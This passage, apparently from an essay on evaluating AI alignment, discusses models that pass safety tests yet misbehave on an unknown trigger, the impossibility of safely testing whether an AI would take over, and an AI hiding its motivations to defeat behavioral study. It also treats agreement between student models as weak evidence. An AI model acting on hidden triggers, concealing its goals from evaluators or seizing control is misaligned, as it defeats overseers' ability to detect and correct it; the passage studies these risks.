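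Ordinary testing can also miss a mismatch that depends on context. In a summary of the researcher Owain Evans's work, Zershaaneh Qureshi describes models that pass standard safety evaluations but misbehave when a prompt contains a trigger that evaluators don't know to test. Behavior on dangerous inputs is even harder to test because, as Carlsmith points out, developers can't safely give an AI a real chance to take over just to see what it does. He proposes studying the AI's behavior extensively on safe inputs and also using tools to examine its internal workings. An AI that deliberately hid its motivations would undermine the behavioral study.

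Agreement between students is much weaker evidence than disagreement. Models pretrained on much the same text will often share concepts that are close to the intended one, and training on the same labels could lead them all to the same wrong concept.
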